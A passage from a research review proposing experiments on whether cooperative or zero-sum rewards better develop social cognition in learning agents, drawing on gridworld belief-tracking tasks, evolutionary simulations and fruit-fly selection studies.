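| Trained cooperatively | 75 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Trained in zero-sum games | 65 | 70 | 67.5 |

An experimenter who used only the competitive test would find zero-sum learners 10 points ahead, and one who used only the cooperative test would find them 10 points behind. Averaged over both tests, the groups are equal. Equal ability would explain all four scores if the cooperative test is 5 points easier and a familiar context adds 10 points.

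Averaging also removes the effect of a fixed habit if each test offers two choices and the right choice in one is the wrong choice in the other. Suppose that a learner picks the visible option with probability p when cooperating and q when competing. It then scores p in the cooperative test and 1 − q in the competitive one, so its average is

½ + (p − q)/2.

A learner that ignores the context has p = q and averages exactly 50%, however strongly it prefers one option.

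Averaging the competitive and cooperative scores is fair only if familiarity helps both groups equally. If practice at competing added 16 points to the competitive score, and practice at cooperating added only 4 to the cooperative score, zero-sum learners would average 6 points higher without understanding others any better. The experiment therefore also needs a test that is equally unfamiliar to both groups.

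The experimenter can use a fresh copy of the learner for each test, so no test affects the next. But unlike an ape, which can notice that a human has become helpful, a trained network keeps the goal it was trained on. If the experimenter moves a zero-sum learner to a cooperative test without further training, it will keep trying to beat its partner. A low score would then reflect that goal rather than how well the learner understands its partner.

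All learners should therefore practise briefly with the test's rewards, including those whose rewards stay the same. The practice partners should be simple enough that practice doesn't teach what the test measures. The experimenter can test copies of each learner at several points during practice. If a gap between the conditions closes quickly, as it did among MacLean and Hare's apes, it probably came from expectations or habits. A persistent gap is better evidence of a difference in social cognition.

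### Tests in which the learner only predicts or advises

In a neutral test, the learner neither helps nor harms the agent it observes. For example, it could watch a stranger search for food alone and predict which box the stranger will open next. It could also tell a third agent where the stranger will go, and earn 1 point for being right whether or not anyone benefits. In both tests, the reward for accuracy is the same whichever condition the learner trained in.

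The learner needs a new way to answer, since its training only taught it to move around and handle objects. The experimenter can add a small output layer to the network and train it on easy cases in which the stranger has seen everything. Keeping the rest of the network fixed is better for the main comparison, because the test then measures what the network already works out about others. If the whole network can change, the test measures how readily it learns to do so, and some of the skill may come from the new training.

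Experiments should include crossed tests as well as neutral ones, because social cognition involves using inferences about others as well as making them. Neutral prediction tests measure only the inference, so crossed tests are needed to show whether the learner can use it for either purpose.

### Tasks borrowed from psychology

Apes and infants can't explain their choices, so researchers who study animals and children have had to find tests that subjects can't pass by following a simple cue. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021) surveys 21 of these tasks as candidates for use in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares that agents move between. It sorts the tasks by what the subject has to reason about, such as preferences, perception, knowledge or beliefs.

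| Task | What the subject does | What it has to track | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yummy-yucky | Sees a person enjoy one food and dislike another, then gives the person one of them | A desire different from its own | Cooperative |
| Role reversal | Shows a partner where food is, or acts on the partner's directions, then swaps roles | What each role involves | Cooperative |
| Sally-Anne | Says where Sally will look for a toy that Anne moved while she was away | A false belief | Neutral |
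| Penny hiding | Hides a penny in one hand while someone tries to guess which | What the guesser can tell | Competitive |
| Box locking | Lets a friendly seal reach a reward but keeps it from a thieving wolf | How to create a false belief | Both |

The box-locking task is a useful model for a fair test because the same child must help one puppet and hinder another, a wolf. As a control, the child can stop the wolf by locking the box in one version, but only by lying to it in another. A child who locks the box but doesn't lie understands the aim of the game and wants to win, so the difficulty must be with deception.

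The goggles task, also in the survey, guards against learned cues. The subject first handles an object that looks opaque from a distance but may be see-through. Someone else then looks through the object, and the subject must judge from its own experience what that person can see. For learning agents, the experimenter could use two colours of screen and let the learner look through each. The learner, which would never have seen a partner behind a screen, would then have to predict what a partner behind each one will do. A rule such as "partners facing me can see me" would fail.

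Michelson and colleagues do not expect any single task to establish whether an agent has a theory of mind. They recommend many variants of each task, so that a wrong explanation of the agent's success is unlikely to fit the results on all of them.

### How the Standoff task works

The survey's main example is competitive feeding, a test in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes for food with a dominant one. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) varied whether the dominant saw an experimenter hide the food, missed the hiding, or saw the hiding but missed the food being moved later. If the subordinate goes for the food more often when the dominant has missed something, the subordinate may be taking account of what the dominant knows.

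The result depends on what the experimenter measures. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments on an earlier version. Both animals could see one piece of food, but only the subordinate could see the other. They confirmed that subordinates obtained more of the hidden food, but did not confirm that subordinates preferred to choose it. A subordinate that chose at random would still get more hidden food, because the dominant takes the visible piece. A test for learning agents should therefore score the learner's first choice, not how much it obtains.

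*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues) turns competitive feeding into a gridworld task. A learner and an opponent face each other across five boxes. The opponent is closer, so it wins if both go for the same box. An experimenter's program puts a large treat and a small one into boxes, may then move them up to twice, and sometimes raises a wall that blocks the opponent's view. The opponent goes to the box where it believes the large treat is. If it doesn't know of a large treat, it goes to the box where it believes the small one is. The learner should choose the best treat that the opponent won't take.

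One of the harder trials runs like this:

1. The wall is up. The large treat goes into box A, and the opponent doesn't see it.
2. The wall comes down. The small treat goes into box B, in full view of the opponent.
3. The wall goes up again, and the two treats swap places. The large treat is now in B and the small one in A.
4. The wall comes down, and both agents can move. The opponent heads for B, expecting to find the only treat it knows about.
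5. The learner should go to A and take the small treat.

A learner with the rule "take the large treat if the opponent hasn't seen it" would go to B and get nothing. To choose correctly, it has to work out where the opponent thinks the small treat is, and notice that the large treat has since moved there.

The opponent can have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, which gives nine combinations. Michelson and colleagues also varied the order of events, which produced 296 sequences. Varying the boxes and the timing brought the total to 47,040 trials. They trained small networks with memory by showing them the right answers, not through reward. Networks trained on the full range of trials scored at least 97%.

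A high score from a network trained on every kind of trial is weak evidence of belief tracking, because the network may have memorised what to do in each. Other networks were trained only on trials with no opponent and trials in which the opponent knew where both treats were. They learned these almost perfectly but did badly when the opponent had missed something. Networks generally did well on new kinds of trial only where the treat of the same size happened to be the right choice. The most informative trials for comparing reward structures are therefore those in which the partner has a kind of belief that neither group met in training.

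A follow-up study helps identify which steps of the task are difficult. In *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda divided the task into steps, such as seeing the treats, tracking what the opponent can see, and working out what it believes. A program with hand-written rules for every step scored 100%. The researchers then replaced the rules for one or more steps with networks, which they trained on the simpler trials.

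Networks that had to learn what the opponent could see generalised worst, scoring 40–52% on the hardest trials, where guessing would give 20%. Making the agent use the same network for its own view and its opponent's view did not reliably help. A test of social cognition should therefore include trials that test only whether the agent can tell if its partner saw an event. Otherwise, an agent that can't judge lines of sight may seem unable to reason about beliefs.

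### One task in three contexts

Standoff is competitive, so it would favour zero-sum learners. Michelson and colleagues suggest a variant with shared rewards, but rewarding the learner for joining its partner would not be enough to make the comparison fair, because with five boxes a learner that guesses will join its partner one time in five and avoid it four times in five.

Locking boxes offers a way round this. A scripted partner watches some or all of the events, then goes to the box where it believes the best treat is. The partner earns a point if that box opens, whatever is inside. Before the partner moves, the learner picks one box without the partner seeing.

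| Version | What the learner's choice does | When the learner earns a point |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Unlocks one box when all five are locked | The partner goes to that box |
| Competitive | Locks one box when all five are open | The partner goes to that box |
| Neutral | Marks one box, with no effect on the partner | The partner goes to that box |

In all three versions, the right answer is the same, a guess succeeds 20% of the time, and knowing the partner's belief is worth the same amount. The versions differ only in how the learner's choice affects the partner. None of the learners has locked or marked boxes before, so they all need practice, which should use only partners that have seen every event.

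The trials should also distinguish tracking the partner's beliefs from following simpler cues. If the partner has seen everything, a learner can succeed by choosing the box with the large treat. In a false-belief trial, this leads to the wrong box. Other trials should rule out success by choosing the last box that changed or the one nearest to the partner. Recording which wrong box the learner chooses will show which cue it follows.

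A test that is too easy or too hard can also hide a difference between the two groups. Tsoi and colleagues chose four-year-olds because most three-year-olds failed their task and five-year-olds were close to perfect. Experimenters should run a pilot to find a level of difficulty at which learners from both conditions score well above chance and well below perfect. They could adjust the difficulty by changing the number of swaps, for instance.

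### Using probes fairly

In the Overcooked study, probes recovered the partner's speed from the networks, and Michelson and colleagues propose probing for beliefs in the same way. In the box task, researchers could test whether a probe can recover which box the partner believes holds the large treat. Comparing conditions this way requires four precautions.

The baseline for a probe should be an untrained network with the same design as the trained ones. A network with random weights still passes on much of what it observes, and a probe may be able to work out the partner's belief from that. If the probe is right 45% of the time on untrained networks, 60% on cooperative learners and 70% on zero-sum learners, then training added 15 points in the cooperative condition and 25 in the zero-sum condition.

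**New partners.** The experimenter should fit the probe on one set of partners and test it on another, and neither set should include partners the learners met in training. This prevents the probe from succeeding by recognising particular individuals.

The experimenter can record one set of episodes and feed the same observations to every network. If each learner generated its own episodes, a zero-sum learner might keep away from its partner and so leave less information for the probe to decode. The recordings should include many trials in which the partner's belief is false, since a probe could otherwise succeed by decoding the treat's actual location. The probes should also be the same size and have the same amount of training.

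An experimenter can test whether the network uses its information about the partner's belief. Suppose the probe finds that the network represents the partner as believing the treat is in box 2. The experimenter changes the network's internal activity so that the probe reads box 4 instead, then lets the network choose. If it now picks box 4, the information probably guides its behaviour. If its choice doesn't change, the information may play no part in the decision. Random changes of the same size provide a control, because any large disturbance can alter a choice. The experimenter should also check that the change hasn't altered what the network represents about the treat's real location, because that could also affect its choice.

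### What different patterns of scores would mean

The entries in the first three columns show which group scores higher.

| Cooperative test | Competitive test | Neutral test | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum learners | Zero-sum learners | Zero-sum learners | Competitive training improved social cognition in general |
| Cooperative learners | Cooperative learners | Cooperative learners | Cooperative training improved it in general |
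| Cooperative learners | Zero-sum learners | Equal | Each group does best in its familiar context, with no sign of a difference in ability |
| Equal | Zero-sum learners | Equal | Zero-sum learners are better at competing, perhaps because of tactics they learned in training |
| Equal | Zero-sum learners | Zero-sum learners | Zero-sum learners infer more about others but do not use it to help them |
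| Equal | Equal | Equal, and above solo learners | Both groups learned about others, with no detectable difference between them |
| Equal | Equal | Equal, and no better than solo learners | No sign that either group learned about others |

Zero-sum learners could lead on all three tests by doing something simpler than tracking beliefs. If they lead when the partner has seen everything but not when its belief is false, they have probably become better at following the treats. If they also lead when the partner has missed an event and knows nothing about a treat, they may be tracking what the partner has seen. The best evidence that they represent what the partner believes would be a lead on false-belief trials of a kind that neither group met in training, especially if changing that representation also changes their choices.

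## Evolutionary models and selection experiments that compare the two pressures

Evolutionary research offers the closest existing comparisons of competition and cooperation. In these studies, individuals that do better leave more offspring, so an ability to model others spreads if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Most of the studies are computer simulations, and a few are experiments with insects.

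### Which depth of reasoning pays

In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) simulated agents that differ only in how deeply they reason about one another. A level-0 agent uses its opponent's past choices to estimate how likely the opponent is to make each choice. A level-1 agent assumes that its opponent is at level 0 and works out what that opponent expects. A level-2 agent must also judge whether its opponent is at level 0 or level 1. The series continues to level 4, and every agent above level 0 assumes that its opponent reasons less deeply than it does.

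The agents played two games. Hide and seek is a zero-sum game equivalent to matching pennies. In battle of the sexes, both players gain by making the same choice, but they disagree about which choice is best. The researchers simulated all 25 pairings of the five levels 500 times in each game and compared payoffs after 512 rounds.

| Pairing | Hide and seek | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Different levels | The deeper reasoner wins, but by less as the gap grows | Both do well |
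| Both at level 0, or both at level 1 | Neither can predict the other | They fail to coordinate |
| Same level, 2 or above | Neither can predict the other | They coordinate well |

These payoffs then determined how a population would evolve. If xₖ is the share of level-k agents, fₖ their average payoff and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population, the share changes at the rate

dxₖ/dt = xₖ(fₖ − f̄),

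so a level spreads if it earns more than average. In hide and seek, level 0 died out first, followed by levels 1, 2 and 3, until only level 4 was left. In battle of the sexes, level 0 vanished quickly and the population settled into a mixture of levels 1 and 2. Each game gave the same result from all 128 starting mixtures.

Deeper reasoning about an opponent helps in hide and seek because the deeper reasoner knows what its opponent expects and does something else. Level-0 agents were almost always wrong about what a level-1 opponent would do next. A level-4 agent gains less against a level-0 opponent than a level-1 agent does, because it has to consider more kinds of opponent. But it still wins, so every extra level of reasoning is an advantage.

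In battle of the sexes, misleading a partner brings no benefit, so even a shallow reasoner can predict a deep one. Two level-0 agents probably fail because they think alike, giving way at the same moment and then both insisting again. Two level-2 agents avoid this because one mistakenly comes to believe that its partner is at level 0 and the other that its partner is at level 1, so they behave like an unequal pair. Level-1 agents earn more than any others when they meet a deeper partner but do badly with each other, so they prosper while they are rare, which keeps both levels in the population.

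These results seem to support the narrow Machiavellian claim, but the population that evolved through competition would fail some tests of social cognition. Its level-4 agents meet only each other and predict each other no better than chance, while pairs of level-2 agents in battle of the sexes predict each other accurately. An experimenter who tested each population with its usual partners would conclude that cooperation had produced agents that were better at modelling others. Level-0 strangers would also be a poor test, since level-1 agents exploit them more successfully than level-4 agents do. The advantage of level 4 would show only against strangers that reason fairly deeply.

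### Two games instead of one

The main weakness of the comparison is that the cooperative and competitive conditions are different games. Devaine and colleagues chose two games in which payoffs depend on predicting the other player, but that doesn't make predictions equally valuable in both.

Battle of the sexes also contains some conflict. In a typical version, a player earns 2 points if both choose its favourite, 1 if both choose the other's favourite, and 0 if they choose differently. Splitting these payoffs into a common part C and a conflict part D, as in the section on payoffs, gives C = 1.5 whenever the choices match and D = 0.5 for the player whose favourite they chose. This conflict may explain why level-1 agents succeed. A level-1 agent expects its partner to follow, so it may keep choosing its favourite until a partner that reasons more deeply recognises this and switches to match.

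In a fully cooperative game with no favourite outcomes, agents would have no reason to hold out. Even level-0 agents would probably settle on a convention, as in cooperative penny matching, so such a game might favour even shallower reasoners than battle of the sexes did.

Neither game could be used for both the competitive and the cooperative condition. Hide and seek has no common-interest part. In the zero-sum version of battle of the sexes, each player should always choose its own favourite, so predicting the other player is useless. A fairer comparison would use penny matching in both conditions and reverse one player's payoffs to switch between them.

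Devaine and colleagues also simulated populations that played both games. Levels 1 and 2 took over once the share of battle of the sexes passed a threshold, which was lower when the agents played for more rounds. But the threshold's exact value means little, because the two games' payoffs have no common scale. If it were 50%, doubling the hide-and-seek payoffs when calculating offspring would move it to 67%.

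Adding two other kinds of player changed little. Players that used the game's equilibrium strategy never survived. Simple reinforcement learners, which repeated whatever had brought them reward, survived only when games were very short.

### Networks that evolve in social dilemmas

In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (McNally, Brown and Jackson, 2012), the agents began as random neural networks. Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating. Mutation could add or remove neurons, up to a limit of ten for computation and ten for memory. A network with none of these neurons repeated its first move. In each generation, the 50 individuals all played one another, and their fitness was their average payoff per round minus a penalty for each neuron. The researchers ran ten populations for 50,000 generations in each of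 two games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does. In the snowdrift game, a player does better to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. The table splits both games' payoffs into common and conflict parts.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma: payoffs | C | D for player 1 | Snowdrift: payoffs | C | D for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
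| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 1, 7 | 4 | −3 | 2, 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 7, 1 | 4 | 3 | 8, 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers measured selection for intelligence by the covariance between fitness and number of neurons. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection was strongest while cooperation was rising from near zero. In the snowdrift game, it was strongest when cooperation was slightly more common than the 23% expected at equilibrium in a single-round game.

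When nearly everyone defects, a network needs no neurons to defect too. As cooperation spreads, networks benefit from cooperating only with players that cooperate in return, which requires neurons. Once most players cooperate, those that always do so score about as well with smaller networks. As these unconditional cooperators multiply, defectors and less generous conditional players exploit them, and cooperation falls again.

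The results also showed signs of an arms race. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks became stronger as more players behaved like tit-for-tat (rank correlation 0.20). In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation was 0.55 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when cooperation was rarer. The researchers attribute this to complex strategies that selected for other complex strategies able to outwit them. Some networks learned to recognise opponents that almost always defected, and then stopped cooperating with them.

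The payoffs stayed fixed during each run, while how often the players cooperated rose and fell. The games also put the players' interests partly in conflict. These runs therefore don't show that cooperative rewards favour intelligence more than competitive ones.

The split suggests that selection would not favour large networks in either the purely cooperative or the zero-sum version of these games. No policy beats always cooperating in the first or always defecting in the second, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Weis and colleagues used. A network without neurons can do either, so the fitness penalty for each neuron would probably eliminate networks that have any. The result therefore fits the mixed-motive hypothesis, but only for games in which conditional strategies have no advantage in either pure version.

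Network size is also a loose measure of social cognition. McNally and colleagues chose it because biologists often compare species by brain size or neuron count. They note that it measures the potential for complex behaviour, not whether the behaviour is wise. A network may use its extra neurons to remember payoffs without estimating anything about its partner.

### Why other simulations disagree

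In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite of what Devaine and colleagues did. Their agents played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass the decision to the other player. In one version, the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass, and the player who takes gets 80%. In the other, the pot stays the same size and only the split changes, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

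Each agent inherited a belief about when the other player would take, and a depth of reasoning from 0 to 4. Deeper reasoning usually led an agent to plan to take earlier, so that it would act before its opponent. With the growing pot, depth 2 became the most common, even though reasoning carried no penalty. With the constant pot, most agents evolved not to reason about the other player.

The two studies are compatible because a fixed habit is good enough in one game but not in the other. With a constant pot, taking as early as possible works well, and an agent born with this habit does as well as one that arrives at it by reasoning. In hide and seek, no fixed choice is safe, because the opponent can learn it. Whether conflict favours deeper reasoning therefore depends on the game. The growing pot is also only partly cooperative, since both players benefit from waiting but each wants to be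 the one who takes.

The centipede agents also learned nothing about individual opponents, so their depth of reasoning is a narrower ability than the one Devaine and colleagues studied. With two other reasoning rules, the best match to human play came mainly from agents of depth 0 and 1, even with the growing pot, so the result depended on which rule the agents used.

Competition can also favour an ability to cooperate, as *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (Gavrilets, 2015) showed with a model of groups. Some groups worked for a benefit that depended only on their own efforts, such as defence against predators ("us versus nature"), while others competed with neighbouring groups for a fixed total ("us versus them"). Individuals' effort and collaborative ability, α, could both evolve. If n members each make effort x, the group achieves nᵅx. With eight members, this is 2.8x for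 α = 0.5 and 8x for α = 1.

Collaborative ability evolved under a much wider range of conditions when groups competed. Gavrilets derives an approximate end point for that case,

α* = 1/s − (n − 1)/ln n,

where s is the cost of the ability. For eight members and s = 0.2, α* is about 1.6, enough to make the group's effort about 30 times that of one member. At s = 0.4 the formula gives a negative number, and the ability stays at its starting level. Against nature, the ability rose only if costs were low, benefits high, groups small and members already fairly good at collaborating.

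This model does not isolate the effect of conflict, though an experimenter could borrow its idea of rewarding teams for beating other teams. Gavrilets explains that selection is stronger between competing groups because one group's success is another's failure. The competitive condition therefore combines more conflict with a stronger incentive to improve, which is the problem that rescaled rewards are meant to prevent. The individuals in the model also don't infer anything about each other, because α is just a number that makes joint effort more productive.

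Stronger incentives have a similar effect in a model with no cooperative condition. In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose modelled males that learn social strategies from one another and use them to compete for mates. They raised the reward for winning without changing the conflict between the males. When a male that won every contest could fertilise 20 females instead of 5, average learning ability rose from 0.30 to 0.36, and the capacity to store strategies rose from 47.5 to 57, out of a maximum of 64.

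In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) varied the mix of challenges within a single model. Individuals used their skills to obtain energy alone, with a partner, against a rival, or with a partner against another pair. A larger brain could hold more skills but used more energy. Replacing solitary challenges with cooperative ones led to smaller brains, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals led to larger brains if extra skill kept bringing substantial gains, and to smaller brains if the gains diminished quickly. In some cases, large-brained rivals made energy so hard to obtain that growing a brain was no longer advantageous.

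The mixture that best matched human brain and body size was about 60% solitary challenges, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. In The Scientist's *What made human brains so big*, David Geary of the University of Missouri called the conclusion that social pressures mattered little "surprising and likely premature" and questioned whether the model captured how hard it is to live in groups. Because the model measures brain mass and a general store of skills, it can't show whether cooperation reduced social cognition in particular.

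Theory of mind can also help an agent choose whom to cooperate with. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player follows the same rule. If Alice refuses to help, the agent must work out whether she is selfish or thinks the agent is selfish. This agent outcompeted most simpler strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Devaine and colleagues found that their agents would defect in that game however deeply they reasoned, because their goals gave no weight to anyone else's payoff. The 2025 study had no zero-sum condition.

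In all these models except the brain-size one, thinking takes no time. In the simulation by Berends, described in the first section, slow negotiations put agents with theory of mind at a disadvantage. These agents did better in individual negotiations but survived for less time, even when agents remembered their partners and turned down incompatible ones. Devaine and colleagues calculated fitness only from success in pairs, which may therefore overstate the benefit of theory of mind.

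### Flies bred without rivals

The closest biological experiment removed competition for mates from fruit fly populations. In *Male cognitive performance declines in the absence of sexual selection*, Hollis and Kawecki split a laboratory population into six populations of 200 flies. In three, they paired each female with one randomly chosen male every generation. In the other three, groups of five males and five females shared a vial, so males competed and females could choose. Hollis and Kawecki tested the flies after about 90 to 110 generations.

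Males from the monogamous populations mated as quickly as the others when alone with one receptive female. When five unreceptive females were also present, the typical monogamous male took 19 minutes longer, an increase of 75%. After 20 minutes, 88% of courting males from the polygamous populations had focused on the receptive female, compared with 62% of those from the monogamous populations.

The difference also appeared in a task unrelated to courtship. Flies smelled one odour while being shaken and another without shaking, and an hour later chose between the two. About 71% of polygamous males chose the odour that had not been paired with shaking, compared with 59% of monogamous males. Females from the two kinds of population did not differ significantly.

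Experiments on learning agents should copy several features of this design. The populations received different treatments but had the same ancestry, food and population size. All the flies spent a generation in common conditions before the tests, so their parents' circumstances could not explain the results. Males from both treatments were equally active and responded equally to the odours before training. The analysis also treated each population as one unit, as an experiment on learning agents should treat each training run. But each treatment had only three populations, so the evidence is limited even though many flies were tested.

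Enforced monogamy removes mate choice and conflict between the sexes as well as competition between rivals. It also reduces the number of flies in each vial from ten to two, so the social complexity account would also predict the same result. Males also had less need to learn which females to court, because they never had to find a receptive one among several.

Monogamy creates some common interest, because all of a male's offspring come from his partner and whatever helps her reproduce helps him. But the pair had no task that required them to understand each other, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether cooperation can promote social cognition. Learning to avoid an odour also doesn't involve inferring what another animal wants or believes.

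The original population was already polygamous, so the experiment shows males losing an ability when competition stops. Hollis and Kawecki can't tell whether selection favoured males that spent less on learning or whether harmful mutations accumulated. Breeding polygamous populations from the monogamous ones would show whether competition can restore the ability. The result may also be specific to flies. Hollis and Kawecki cite comparisons of primates and bats in which species with less competition for mates had relatively larger brains, perhaps because pair bonds are demanding.

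*Social competition stimulates cognitive performance in a sex-specific manner* (Rouse, McDowall and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on seed beetles that also found that males performed worse on cognitive tests after generations of enforced monogamy. Rouse, McDowall and colleagues' own experiment looked for an effect within a fruit fly's lifetime. They kept each fly for ten days alone, with a fly of its own species and sex, or with a same-sex fly of a distantly related species that was not a sexual rival.

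Males that had lived with a rival were better than solitary males at finding a virgin female among mated ones and at learning to avoid an odour. Males that had lived with the other species showed neither improvement. Females learned odours better after living with the other species, though their preferences for the odours had also changed.

The second species is a clever but imperfect control for the effect of company. Males stayed closer to partners of their own species and interacted with them more, so they had more social contact as well as more competition. The researchers also compared each group with solitary flies in separate experiments, with 58 males in the odour analysis for rivals and only 30 for the other species. A significant result in only one experiment doesn't establish that rivals had a greater effect. Comparing the two groups directly, with equal numbers, would be more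 convincing.

### What selection can reveal about learning

The programmers of the hide-and-seek simulations gave each agent a complete method for reasoning about others, so no agent had to discover one. Each agent kept its method for life, and selection showed which method earned the most reward. This design is closer to measuring the value of partner information than to training a learner. It shows how much reward deeper reasoning could bring, but a network may never learn to reason that way.

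Trained agents' scores don't show whether they have found it. For example, Garcia Segura and colleagues' language models earned near-zero payoffs at penny matching, as would two random players or two level-4 agents.

Selection also compares individuals with one another, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts each agent to get more reward than it did before. In a cooperative game, a deep reasoner may raise its partner's payoff at least as much as its own, which helps shallow types survive. A learner with a shared reward can still benefit from reasoning better, even if its partner benefits equally. The mixture of levels 1 and 2 is therefore a poor guide to what cooperative training would produce.

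Reliance on a capable partner is more likely to carry over to learning agents. If two cooperative agents learn together, one might learn to adapt while the other stays predictable, so the experimenter should test both. If the partner is frozen and can't adapt within an episode, the learner has to do the adapting.

The evolutionary models also differ from the proposed experiment in penalising brain size. Each neuron reduced an evolving network's fitness, and large brains used energy in the model of human evolution. The proposed experiment uses networks of the same size in both conditions, with no penalty for unused capacity. Cooperative training therefore need not produce weaker social cognition, even if cooperation leads to smaller brains in evolution.

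The networks in McNally and colleagues' study come closest to learning from scratch, because they started at random and were not given strategies to use, but they improved only through mutation and selection across generations. A reinforcement learner gets feedback on its own actions throughout training, so it might find strategies that mutation rarely reaches, or settle early on a convention that a varied population would have disrupted.

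Agents with fixed levels of reasoning could still be useful in a learning experiment. Before training, the experimenter could have agents of levels 0, 1 and 2 play with the planned partners under both reward structures. If moving from level 0 to level 1 added 0.3 points a round in the zero-sum condition but only 0.1 in the cooperative one, zero-sum learners would have three times as much to gain from the same improvement, and the experimenter should adjust the partners or the game. After training, the same agents could serve as unfamiliar opponents. In hide and seek, for example, a learner that beats level-0 opponents but loses to level-2 ones is behaving like a level-1 reasoner, whatever method it uses.

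## A complete experiment, with numbers of runs and decision rules

The experiment below combines the earlier design choices. Its task resembles the one in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019), where the learner played a subordinate chimpanzee in a small gridworld. The learner gained 1,000 points for eating food that a dominant agent could not see and lost 1,000 for eating food that the dominant could see. After 20 million steps, the best version took the food in 93% of the cases where it should have and left it in 99% of the cases where it shouldn't have taken it. So a small network with memory can learn a task of this size. But the study had no cooperative version, and every dominant had the same eyesight, so the learner had nothing to learn about individual partners.

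### The task

Four covered food sites stand in a ring. The learner plays 20 rounds with the same partner, and each round has three steps:

1. A program hides four foods (red, blue, green and yellow), one at each site. An agent with good eyesight sees three of the sites being filled and can work out the fourth.
2. The learner and the partner choose a site at the same time. The learner's network has one output for each site, and the program moves the learner to the one it chooses, so it never has to learn a route.
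3. Each agent sees where the other went, and both receive their payoffs.

In the original, mixed-motive game, both agents gain 1 point if they choose the same site and lose 1 if they choose opposite sites. If they choose neighbouring sites, the agent further clockwise gains 2 and the other loses 2. Each agent therefore gains by choosing the same site as the other, but gains more by choosing the next site clockwise.

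Splitting these payoffs as before gives a common part C of 1 or −1 and a conflict part D of 2 or −2. We double C for the cooperative condition and multiply the original payoffs by about 0.9 so that all three conditions have the same spread. The table shows the learner's payoff first and the partner's second.

| Learner's site, relative to the partner's | Cooperative | Mixed-motive | Zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
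| Same | 2, 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 0 |
| One step clockwise | 0, 0 | 1.8, −1.8 | 2, −2 |
| Opposite | −2, −2 | −0.9, −0.9 | 0, 0 |
| One step anticlockwise | 0, 0 | −1.8, 1.8 | −2, 2 |

A learner that guesses averages 0 in every condition, and its payoffs have a standard deviation of about 1.4.

Half of the partners in the frozen pool are food-seekers, each with one favourite food. Some have good eyesight and always find it. The others see only the two nearest sites, and if their favourite isn't there, they pick one of the other two sites at random. The other half of the pool react to the learner. Followers go to the site the learner chose in the previous round, and avoiders go to the site opposite it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) used a similar range of simulated agents, which differed in their preferences among four objects. Twenty percent of them were penalised so heavily for moving that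 they generally went to the closest object.

A learner that ignores its partner averages 0 points a round with this pool. In the cooperative and zero-sum conditions, a learner that knows its partner's type earns 2 points a round, except when a short-sighted partner has to guess. The learner then knows only that the partner will choose one of two neighbouring sites, and earns 1 point on average. If half the food-seekers are short-sighted, knowing the partner's type is worth an average of 1.75 points a round with food-seekers and 2 with followers and avoiders. The value of partner information across the pool, V, is then about 1.9 in these two conditions and about 1.7 in the mixed-motive condition.

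Another foraging study shows that this value can shrink when food is easy to find. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, trained agents to compete for food on maps they could only partly see. Some agents had an extra module that predicted which food the opponent was heading for. Where food was scattered and visibility poor, these agents collected 0.64 more items per game than agents without the module. Where food was dense, the advantage was at most 0.23 items once the ordinary agents had learned the game well, because an agent that lost one item could find another nearby. In the ring game, by contrast, a learner can't make up for a wrong prediction until the next round.

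The module also gave well-trained agents almost no advantage against an opponent that tracked them. Petran and Edelkamp explain that an agent already knows its own position, so it has little to infer. This is a reason not to fill the pool with opponents that follow or avoid the agent.

The food never moves after the program hides it, so no partner in the pool has a false belief about where it is. False beliefs appear only in the tests.

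### The groups

| Learner's payoff | Partners | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, mixed-motive or zero-sum | Frozen pool | 80 learners for each payoff |
| Cooperative, mixed-motive or zero-sum | Co-learning population | 80 populations of four for each payoff |
| Cooperative or zero-sum | Yoked: copies saved from cooperative or zero-sum populations | 80 learners for each of the four combinations |
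| Solo: points for finding a named colour | None | 80 learners |

Learners in a population play half their games with one another and half with the frozen pool. Weis and colleagues found that such a mixture keeps information about partners useful even if the learners settle into a convention. Yoked learners also play half their games with the pool. In the other half, they play with saved copies, in the order in which the copies were saved. Each yoked learner gets copies from a different population. The yoked groups separate the effect of the learner's reward from the effect of the partners it meets.

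The mixed-motive hypothesis has to be tested in the populations, because partners there can learn to behave differently when another agent gets ahead of them. A frozen partner can't learn, and if its next site is known, the best reply is one step clockwise in both the mixed-motive and the zero-sum game.

The ring experiment involves 1,600 learners, which may be feasible. *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports at least 50 runs per experiment in simple gridworlds, with run times from under a minute to about ten hours on ordinary processors. At ten hours per learner, the experiment would take 16,000 hours (about 1.8 years) on a single processor core, or about a week on 100 cores.

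### A check that must find no difference

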